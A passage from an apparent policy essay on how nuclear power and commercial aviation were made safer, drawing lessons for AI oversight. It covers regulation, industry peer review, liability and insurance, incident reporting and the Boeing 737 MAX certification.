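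The commission was just as critical of the NRC. The agency had separated from the AEC so that it would no longer promote the industry it regulated, but the commission thought some of the promotional outlook had survived. Before the accident, the NRC had left safety problems common to many plants unresolved for years, and it had delayed a requirement for better instruments after the industry objected. A plant seeking a licence had to show that it could survive one failure at a time, but did not have to show that it could survive two independent failures together. One inspector had finished an inspection of the plant shortly before the accident by reading records and talking to staff, without examining any equipment.

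The commission warned that "regulations alone cannot assure safety" and that the volume of them had led companies to equate compliance with safety. So it asked for a stronger regulator and an industry that would "set and police its own standards". It wanted one administrator to replace the five NRC commissioners, state and local emergency plans as a condition of every new licence, accredited training schools for operators, and new plants as far from large populations as possible.

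President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more authority. The NRC issued no new operating licences for nearly a year, then required many changes, including regular simulator training, an engineer on every shift to advise the operators, and an instrument to show how close the cooling water was to boiling. Utilities and local governments had to prepare evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. The NRC also required owners to carry insurance for cleaning up their own sites, since GPU's trouble had shown that an owner might be unable to pay for it. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a book-length history, calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

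### Hostages of each other

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta, in 1979 without waiting for the commission's report. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Every company that operated a reactor joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams, which include engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, spend around two weeks watching people work and then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the chief executives and tells them at an annual meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. It also collects incident reports from all plants and sends out the lessons, which nobody was doing in 1978.

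*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the standard explanation of why companies with no obligation to one another would submit to this. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that the public would not tolerate another accident and that one bad operator could close every plant in the country. If the 72 reactors operating in 1979 were all equally risky, a company that owned two of them faced about 97% of its risk of an industry-wide shutdown from reactors it did not control. However much it spent on its own plants, it could remove at most the other 3%.

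A shared interest isn't enough to make firms cooperate, because each would like the others to do the work. INPO was unusual in having only a few dozen members, who met often and did not compete for customers, so they could be frank with each other. It also had the backing of an insurer. In 1980 the utilities founded a mutual company, now Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to insure the costs that had nearly ruined GPU, such as clean-up and replacement electricity. According to the NRC, NEIL is the only company that sells the on-site insurance the agency requires. It insures only INPO members and charges less for plants with better grades.

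NEIL's members therefore pay for each other's mistakes. After workers cracked the containment building at the Crystal River plant in Florida in 2009, NEIL agreed to pay a total of $835 million, more than the liability pool had paid on all its claims in six decades. On-site insurance is backed by more money and better information than the liability policy, and it probably does more for safety, although it protects the owner's property and not the neighbours.

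Rees also thought that INPO worked only because the NRC stood behind it. The best example is Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the chief executive and the president both left. Peer pressure succeeded only after the regulator had closed the plant. People who propose a similar body for AI developers sometimes leave out the regulator's role.

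### How good is the evidence that it worked?

American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 the average reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. Plants produced about 56% of their possible output in 1980 and about 90% from 2002. No large American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

The absence of another US meltdown since Three Mile Island is fairly good, but not overwhelming, evidence that reactors became safer. US reactors had about 400 reactor-years of operation before the accident and have had about 4,500 since. If the risk in each reactor-year had never changed, and there had been exactly one meltdown in the whole period, the chance of it falling in the first 400 would be about 8%. It is also unclear whether any improvement came from INPO, the NRC's new rules, better engineering or experience,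 because all of them arrived at about the same time.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides some evidence on the effect of licensing alone. It finds that reactors that spent longer under review for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, with a 1% longer review associated with about 0.4% fewer events a month. Taken literally, this means that halving the review time would lead to about a third more events, which is relevant to the deadlines the NRC received in 2025. The result holds under many controls, but review length is not random. Some reviews may have taken longer because the plant's owner was fixing problems, in which case the fixes would explain the better safety record.

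Changes in reactor ownership offer another way to examine how markets affect safety. Around 2000, electric utilities whose prices were set by state regulators sold about half of US reactors to independent power companies. An independent company lost revenue when a reactor stood idle, while a regulated utility could often still recover its costs from customers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety measures at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also produced more electricity.

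This is one of the few direct tests of whether a profit motive harms reactor safety, and the result was reassuring. However, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) identified problems in the data and methods of this line of research, which uses events that interrupt a reactor's normal running. Correcting these problems made the estimated improvement in safety much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant without the data for 2008 and 2009. The sales probably did not harm safety, but it is unclear whether they improved it much.

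Even the more optimistic result is about frequent, small events. An unplanned shutdown immediately costs the owner money, so the owner wants fewer of them. A precaution against an accident that may never happen during a manager's career brings no such reward, and a company that has become very good at keeping its reactor running may be reluctant to shut it down for an inspection.

In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the lids of reactors like Davis-Besse in Ohio and wanted owners to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. When workers examined the lid, they found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding in the reactor's pressure.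 Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid for years. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the company paid a record NRC fine of $5.45 million and later $28 million to settle a criminal case.

Nobody stopped the corrosion in time, even though every layer of discipline was in place. The NRC had inspectors living near the plant, INPO's teams had been coming for two decades, NEIL was pricing the risk, and the owner stood to lose a reactor. In the system's favour, no accident happened, other owners promptly checked their own lids afterwards, and a two-year closure is a serious punishment. But luck was involved, and the hostages theory doesn't explain why peers would notice a problem that the plant's own managers aren't looking for.

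### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan's 1961 Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes a reactor's operator solely and strictly liable for nuclear damage, with no upper limit. In 2011 each large plant needed cover of ¥120 billion, then about $1.5 billion, so victims had an unlimited claim with relatively little money behind it. The American scheme at the time limited claims but could raise about $12.6 billion, about eight times as much.

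The Act also excused the operator from liability for damage caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster, and it let the government help an operator whose liability exceeded its cover. Private insurers wouldn't cover earthquake damage, so the state did, for a fee.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami some 14 to 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water flooded the backup generators, and without power for cooling, the cores of three reactors melted. The day before, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had a stock-market value of about ¥3.4 trillion. In December 2023 the government estimated the cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, more than double its estimate ten years earlier.

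| Part of the cost | Estimate | Planned source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to victims | ¥9.2 trillion | TEPCO's profits and a levy on all nuclear operators |
| Decommissioning the reactors | ¥8 trillion | TEPCO |
| Decontaminating land | ¥4 trillion | Sale of the state's shares in TEPCO |
| Storing contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion | Taxes |

TEPCO's shareholders could lose at most about 15% of that total. The government kept the company out of bankruptcy, partly because it supplied electricity to Tokyo and partly because bondholders would have been paid before victims. In September 2011 the government set up a fund that borrows with state backing and gives TEPCO the money to pay claims. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators repay the fund over decades, and customers pay much of this through their electricity bills. In July 2012 the fund put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took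 a majority of its voting rights.

Japan in effect created a retrospective premium after the Fukushima accident. American reactor owners had agreed to theirs in advance, so they knew what they might owe, and victims had a source of money that did not depend on a new law. But the Japanese fund could grow with the claims, whereas expanding the American one required an act of Congress. TEPCO made its first provisional payments, usually ¥1 million per household, about six weeks after the disaster. In Pennsylvania, where there were far fewer people to pay, the money was ready when the governor advised the first families to leave.

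Under the rescue, TEPCO's shares kept trading, though their price fell by more than 90%, and banks and bondholders got their money back. Investors in other Japanese utilities may reasonably expect the same treatment after another accident, and lenders who expect a rescue have no reason to ask whether a plant's seawall is high enough.

### The case against the executives

In March 2012 TEPCO shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf, so any award would go to TEPCO and not to victims. Their claim eventually exceeded ¥23 trillion, about $160 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the former executives to pay ¥13.3 trillion. The presiding judge found that they had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami (Fortune, 2022). According to CNIC's *News Watch*, the newsletter of a Japanese anti-nuclear group, the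 sum consisted of ¥1.6 trillion for decommissioning, ¥4.6 trillion for decontamination and similar measures, and about ¥7.1 trillion for compensation to victims.

In 2002 a government panel warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 calculations based on this assessment gave a possible wave of more than 15 metres at the plant. TEPCO's managers doubted the assessment and asked a society of civil engineers to study the question. By 2011 they had built no defences against such a wave.

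In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the court found a wave of that size had not been foreseeable, despite the 2002 assessment. One plaintiff told Arab News Japan (2025) that she would take the case to the Supreme Court. The criminal courts had already acquitted three former executives, and The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* contrasts this with the 2022 civil ruling. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to victims for failing to make TEPCO act.

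Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much directors should owe for accidents that are extremely unlikely and extremely damaging. The size of the 2022 award had almost no deterrent value because the four retired executives could not pay it. A judgment against directors deters others only if they expect courts to find them at fault, and they have had less reason to expect that since 2025.

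### Did unlimited liability buy more care?

Suppose a seawall and waterproof generator rooms would have cost TEPCO ¥50 billion and prevented the accident. The accident caused a loss of ¥23.4 trillion, so the spending would have been worthwhile for society if the chance of the wave over the plant's remaining life was above about 0.2%. A company that counted only the ¥3.4 trillion its shareholders could lose would spend the money only if the chance was above about 1.5%. If the chance was between those two figures, the judgment-proof problem explains why TEPCO did not build the defences.

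The 2002 assessment was well above both, putting the chance of such an earthquake within thirty years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. Even if only one in three such earthquakes had flooded the plant, the wall would have been worth building for TEPCO's own sake. So the most likely explanation is that its managers did not believe the assessment, or did not want to. If they thought the chance was close to zero, no liability rule would have persuaded them to build the wall, with or without a cap.

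When a plant's owner does not confront a safety question, somebody else has to force it to. The Japanese regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement the United States had abandoned in 1974. A parliamentary inquiry in 2012 blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Japanese utilities also depended on each other's safety, because an accident at one could lead to shutdowns at all of them. The last of the country's working reactors shut down in May 2012. The utilities had created a body to promote safety in 2005, but it had far less authority than INPO, and they replaced it with one closer to the American model only after the accident.

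The best comparison is with Tohoku Electric, a smaller Japanese utility under the same law. It had built its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above sea level after an engineer on its planning committee argued for higher ground. Onagawa was the closest nuclear plant to the epicentre, and a wave about 13 metres high reached it, but its reactors shut down safely. Tohoku Electric had less to lose than TEPCO, so in Shavell's model it should have taken less care.

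## Commercial airlines: licensing, accident investigation and incident reporting

Aviation has licences for pilots, aircraft and airlines, compulsory insurance, liability rules, public accident investigators and a reporting system for near misses. The licences and the liability rules are older than the nuclear industry. A crash that destroys a full airliner can kill several hundred people, but it rarely costs more than the airline's insurers have agreed to pay, so aviation would have few rules if regulation followed losses that firms can't pay for.

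### An industry that asked for licences

Before 1926 no federal law stopped anyone in the United States from building an aircraft, flying it and selling rides. Many pilots were barnstormers, who toured the country performing stunts and taking up paying passengers. The industry's yearbook attributed 66% of fatal accidents in 1924 to them. Customers had little way of knowing which pilots were dangerous, and a bad crash could put them off flying altogether. Other people's crashes therefore hurt companies that hoped to run scheduled services, much as the Three Mile Island accident hurt well-run utilities.

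The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces its origins to the Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on May 20, 1926. According to the FAA (2012), industry leaders pressed him for the law because they believed the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* adds that many people feared chaos as the skies filled with unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies* uses nearly the same words, so these official histories probably aren't independent of each other. The archivist Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, gives much of the credit for the law to Coolidge's political skill. In both accounts, the law was meant to help the industry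 grow.

The Act instructed the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy, investigate accidents and set up airways. It also instructed him to foster air commerce, so he had to both promote and regulate the industry, as the AEC later did with nuclear power. Congress kept promotion among the FAA's main duties until 1996, when it changed the law after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

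Flying was still dangerous in the first years of licensing. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* reports 24 fatal accidents in 1929 and about one accident for every million miles flown in 1928 and 1929. At that rate, a thousand-mile flight had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident. Traffic was growing fast after Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic crossing in 1927, so inexperienced pilots and companies may explain some of the crashes.

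### The crashes behind the 1938 and 1958 Acts

In May 1935 a Transcontinental & Western Air (TWA) airliner ran low on fuel in bad weather and crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico and four other people. The Commerce Department investigated and mostly blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department, which ran the radio beacons the crew had relied on. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave investigations to a separate Air Safety Board, but President Roosevelt abolished the board two years later and moved its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also controlled fares and routes. Airlines had supported the 1938 Act largely because this economic control protected them from rivals who cut fares or bid for mail contracts at a loss.

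On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both planes were flying outside the airspace where controllers kept aircraft apart, so each crew was responsible for seeing the other. Congress paid for more radar and more controllers, but in April and May 1958 two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people. The Federal Aviation Act, passed that August, created the FAA and put it in charge of a single traffic system for civil and military aircraft.

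The airlines and their insurers could pay the damages from the Grand Canyon collision. But no airline acting alone could protect its passengers from other aircraft, because traffic control works only if one authority directs everyone in the same airspace. This is a good reason to regulate even firms that can pay their damages in full, and it is separate from Shavell's argument and the fear of mistaken verdicts.

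### What an airline owes its passengers

The Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on international flights, presumed that the airline was at fault when a passenger died, so the family did not have to prove carelessness. In return, it capped the airline's liability at 125,000 gold francs per passenger, which was about $8,300 after the United States devalued the dollar in 1934. The airline could avoid paying by proving that it had taken all necessary measures, and the family could break the cap by proving wilful misconduct.

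As incomes rose, the cap came to look very low, especially to Americans. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It stayed after airlines serving the country agreed to pay up to $75,000 per passenger regardless of fault. In 1995 many of the world's large airlines agreed to give up the cap, and governments wrote a similar rule into the Montreal Convention of 1999.

Under the Montreal Convention, an airline owes proven damages for a passenger's death up to a threshold, even if it was not negligent. Above the threshold, its liability is unlimited unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else alone caused the death. The treaty states the threshold in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit the International Monetary Fund bases on several currencies.

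| Rule | Amount per passenger | Approximate dollars at the time | How a family gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1929 | 125,000 gold francs | $8,300 (from 1934) | Prove wilful misconduct |
| Hague Protocol, 1955 | 250,000 gold francs | $16,600 | Prove intent or recklessness |
| 1966 agreement, flights serving the US | $75,000 | $75,000 | Prove wilful misconduct |
| Montreal, 1999 | 100,000 SDR | $135,000 | Automatic, unless the airline disproves fault |
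| Montreal, since December 2024 | 151,880 SDR | $200,000 | Automatic, unless the airline disproves fault |

These treaties cover passengers on international journeys. State law governs most claims from domestic flights in the United States, and some states once capped damages for wrongful deaths, including those in airline crashes.

The Warsaw Convention and the Price-Anderson Act each began as protection for a young industry, but airlines gave up their liability cap voluntarily, while the nuclear cap now runs to 2065. Airlines could afford to do this because a crash involves a limited number of passengers, so insurers can estimate the total even when liability to each passenger is unlimited.

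### Losses that insurers could pay, and one they would not

A crash that killed 300 passengers would cost a little over $1 billion if the airline owed each family $3 million and lost an aircraft worth $150 million. Large airlines commonly buy $1.5 billion or more of liability cover for a single accident, shared among many insurers. After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, the head of India's state reinsurer estimated that claims would be about $475 million.

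Airline insurers also have accident data to work from. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents, 8 of them fatal, on 38.7 million flights in 2025, whereas American nuclear insurers have never had a severe release to study. Aviation comes much closer than nuclear power to meeting the conditions for market discipline, since crashes are visible, the airline usually survives them, and the industry has enough of them for insurers to learn from.

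Most of the people killed in the attacks of September 11, 2001, were on the ground, and the damage ran to tens of billions of dollars. American and United each had about $1.5 billion of liability cover per aircraft, and the shares of United's parent company had been worth less than $2 billion the day before. Insurers responded by using a clause that let them cancel war and terrorism cover at seven days' notice. They withdrew airlines' cover worldwide for damage to people and property outside the aircraft, then offered it back with a limit of $50 million. Many banks and leasing companies required far more cover than that before an airline could fly the aircraft they had financed, so a large part of the world's fleet was about to be grounded.

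Governments then provided cover themselves. On September 22 Congress limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their existing insurance and set up a fund that eventually paid about $7 billion to victims and families, most of whom gave up the right to sue. It also gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered $10 billion in loan guarantees. For any terrorist attack in the next six months, the government could cap an airline's liability to third parties at $100 million and pay the rest. The FAA sold airlines war cover until 2014.

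This episode fits the judgment-proof argument better than any other in airline history. The loss exceeded what the firms could pay, and new liability rules followed eleven days later. Those rules protected airlines and compensated victims but didn't make another attack less likely. The preventive measures, including federal passenger screening and stronger cockpit doors, were separate. The insurers' withdrawal also gave no airline a reason to have better security than the others, because it affected them all alike.

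### What passengers and investors did after crashes

Insurance pays the victims' families and replaces the aircraft, so an airline's own loss after an ordinary crash comes mainly from passengers who switch to other airlines and from higher premiums. In the late 1980s economists tried to measure this loss.

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared each airline's demand after an accident with an estimate of the demand it should have expected. They found little or no effect before 1978, when Congress began to end control of fares and routes, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the temporary loss at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline. Yet the value of the airline's shares fell by only $4.5 million on average. The shares should have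 fallen further if investors had expected to lose anything like $40 million, so the demand estimate is probably the less reliable of the two.

Borenstein and Zimmerman call the fall in share value small relative to the total social cost of an accident. If society would pay $1 million to prevent each death, which is a low figure, a crash that kills 100 people does at least $100 million of harm, more than twenty times the $4.5 million fall in share value.

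An average over all crashes might understate the losses of airlines that were at fault. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, tested this by separating crashes that the FAA attributed to pilot error from the rest. An earlier summary, the Cato Institute's *The Flight from Equity* (1988), describes 56 fatal crashes of listed American airlines between 1964 and 1979. Airlines lost an average of 2.4% of their share value, or $7.3 million, after the 31 crashes caused by pilot error, but their shares did not react to the other 25. The economists attributed about a third of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to lost business and goodwill.

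The summary concludes that consumers can recognise airlines with poor safety records and will choose other airlines. It also cites Andrew Chalk's research on aircraft manufacturers, which found that after 19 crashes between 1966 and 1981 in which the manufacturer was at fault, its shares lost an average of 3.8%, or about $21 million.

These results show that investors can tell a blameless airline from a careless one, but not that the penalty is large enough to make spending on safety profitable. Suppose an airline has a 2% chance each year of a pilot-error crash that would kill 100 people, and extra training for $200,000 a year would halve it. Counting each life at $1 million again, the training prevents $1 million of expected harm a year but saves shareholders only $73,000, or 1% of $7.3 million. The airline will buy the training only if its insurers notice it and cut the premium by enough,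 or if a rule requires it.

Some economists doubt that airlines' share losses after accidents reflect investors' views about safety. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline share prices after accidents, but attributed them to investors using the shares as short-term investments. They concluded that the losses give airlines no direct motive to be safer. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, cites several studies suggesting that accidents have a limited long-term effect on share prices.

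Savage also asks why airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals. In his model, some passengers would pay extra for a safer airline, and airlines would earn more by offering different levels of safety than by all offering the same. In practice, he argues, airlines conclude that passengers would not notice better-than-average safety and so would not pay for it.

Passengers have very little evidence for judging an airline's safety. The recent worldwide rate is about one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, according to Trust Radio's *51 accidents recorded out of 38.7m flights in 2025*, which relays IATA's figures. An airline with twice that rate and 500,000 flights a year has about a 41% chance of going five years without a fatal accident, so a clean record is as weak a guide to safety for airlines as it is for reactors. An inspector can learn much more from maintenance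 records and crew training, without waiting for a crash.

### Investigation without blame, and orders that bind

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American airline accidents since 1967. At first it was part of the Department of Transportation, as was the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that investigators could criticise the FAA without answering to the same department. The dispute over Senator Cutting's death had raised the same problem forty years earlier.

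After a crash, the board recovers the wreckage and the flight recorders and interviews witnesses. It asks the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA to lend experts, since they know the aircraft best, but it keeps lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. It then publishes a probable cause and recommendations. International rules state that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and not to apportion blame. Courts decide separately who must pay damages, and American law bars the board's conclusions from those suits, although the parties can use much of the factual evidence. People therefore have less reason to hide what they know from investigators, though pilots and companies know that facts they reveal may hurt them later.

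The NTSB has no power to order changes. In 2025, it adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new safety recommendations, 14 of them urgent. The FAA must reply to those addressed to it, but it may decline them. If it agrees that a type of aircraft has a dangerous flaw, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify every aircraft of that type. It is illegal to fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. One airline's crash can therefore lead to repairs at all the others within days, which a damages award against the first airline would not achieve.

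The system is weakest at the step between learning of a hazard and ordering a change. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk. Early in the investigation, it reported that the FAA's own data showed more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, nobody with authority had acted on the warnings.

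Outside the United States, many investigations never produce a public report. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 551 airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024, with an average of 11.8 fatal accidents a year. According to the magazine Airways, final reports have appeared for about 58% of the accidents in that period and 41% of the fatal ones, so roughly 35 fatal accidents have no published final report.

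### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. Its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died, according to NASA (2021).

Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS*, a paper NASA published about the reporting system it later built, the pilots discovered their mistake after landing and reported it to United's new internal safety programme. United warned all its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning pilots at other airlines. *Secret is safe*, from AOPA, an association of private pilots, says United did report the incident outside the company, but the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. In both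 accounts, pilots at other airlines were not warned.

The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, but it soon realised that pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to run the programme instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976, and the FAA paid for most of it.

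Airlines must report accidents to the NTSB, much as some recent laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but reports to NASA are voluntary. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system handles them:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends in an account of what went wrong.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they can send an alert to whoever has the power to fix it.
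3. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail.
4. Staff remove everything that could identify the reporter and return the part of the form with the name on it, which serves as proof that the person reported.
5. The most useful accounts go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The proof matters because reporting can protect a pilot's licence. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

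Under these conditions, the FAA gives up some deterrence in exchange for information. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake, and harms nobody, may be the only person who knows why it happened. The threat of suspension would do little to prevent an unintended mistake, but it could easily discourage the pilot from admitting it. The exchange makes less sense for deliberate violations, which the waiver excludes. In 1979, when the FAA proposed to narrow the protection, the president of the private pilots' association told Congress that this would damage safety.

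The system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In 2023 it received 106,087 reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts. The share of reports that lead to an alert has fallen from about one in 11 in the first quarter to about one in 600 between 2014 and 2023. Many reports now probably describe familiar problems, and some pilots file mainly for the protection.

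Most alerts concern small, practical matters. In 2023 one led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move an "X" painted on closed pavement because crews could miss it in bad weather. Another led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. NASA cannot order such changes, so the airport, the manufacturer or the FAA must agree to make them.

Voluntary reports also can't measure how dangerous flying is. *ASRS* acknowledges that they are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports may reflect more hazards, more honest reporting or an easier form. *ASRS* explains why airlines' internal programmes, which have multiplied since the 1990s, can't replace a shared system. A company may be tempted to suppress a finding that embarrasses it or helps its competitors, and other airlines can't learn from a lesson that stays inside one company, as happened in 1974.

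### How much safer flying became, and why

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures the risk that a passenger will die on a flight. This measure is useful for comparisons over time because it accounts for growth in traffic and for how many people survive a crash. The first and last two figures below come from MIT News' *Study* and the others from a summary by MIT News.

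| Period | Worldwide risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century, but recent years have been less steady. IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from 244 in 2024 and 72 in 2023. Its measure of fatality risk rose to 0.17 per million flights, above the five-year average of 0.12. IATA attributes over 77% of the 2025 deaths to the Air India crash and the Washington collision. With so few crashes, a single one can dominate a year's figures, so one bad year is weak evidence about the trend. American airlines had gone almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash before the Washington collision.

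Regulation is only one possible cause of the long improvement. Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and navigation, weather forecasting and simulators have all improved. The timing of the decline in the United States is also some reason for caution about crediting the newer institutions. According to *An Unfortunate Pattern Observed in U.S. Domestic Jet Accidents*, the risk of death on domestic jets fell rapidly for two decades, then showed no trend from 1975 to 1989. The rapid fall coincided with the arrival of jets, radar control and the creation of the FAA. The flat period began just as the NTSB became independent and NASA began collecting incident reports. These figures show no large, immediate safety gain from either change, though major crashes were rare enough for chance to hide a modest one.

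The reporting system may have helped more slowly, through training. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) suggests that new training methods from the 1970s explain the unusually good record of 1980 to 1984. Crews practised whole flights in simulators and learned cockpit resource management, which teaches them to share work and speak up when a captain is making a mistake. NASA describes its reports as key to the development of this training. But the same Flight Safety Foundation article records an abrupt reversal in 1985 to 1989, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents its work prevented.

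The effects of better equipment and regulation often cannot be separated, because regulators made airlines buy the equipment. Some airliners already carried a device that warned pilots when they were getting too close to the ground, and the FAA required it on large airliners soon after the TWA crash. After a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. Without these rules, some airlines would have waited longer to install the devices.

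Differences between airlines that fly similar aircraft also suggest that operations, maintenance and oversight matter a great deal to safety. In 2025 airlines on the registry of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The whole gap can't be attributed to the audit, since airlines that join may already be better run or come from countries with better airports and stricter regulators.

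Regulation also shapes the aircraft, because an airliner cannot carry passengers until the authorities have certified its design. The FAA leaves much of the detailed checking to the manufacturer's own employees, an arrangement that was heavily criticized after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

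## The Boeing 737 MAX: when certification was delegated to the manufacturer

An airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the FAA's safety rules, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the finished aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives do much of the checking for both. They legally act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. The FAA approved the 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

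The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Its judgements of Boeing and the FAA are harsh, but the internal emails and test results it describes are harder to dispute than those judgements.

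### How the software came to depend on one sensor

Boeing built the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The company put larger engines, in a new position, on a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

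Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to move to the MAX without simulator training, because that made the aircraft cheaper for airlines. In 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 on order and could buy 191 more, so the requirement might have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract.

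In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In June 2013 Boeing staff decided, with an authorised representative's agreement, to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

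In 2015 another representative asked whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing didn't change the design. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the more powerful version. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing did not reassess how the more powerful version might fail. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved that version, told the committee he hadn't known that MCAS depended on a single sensor.

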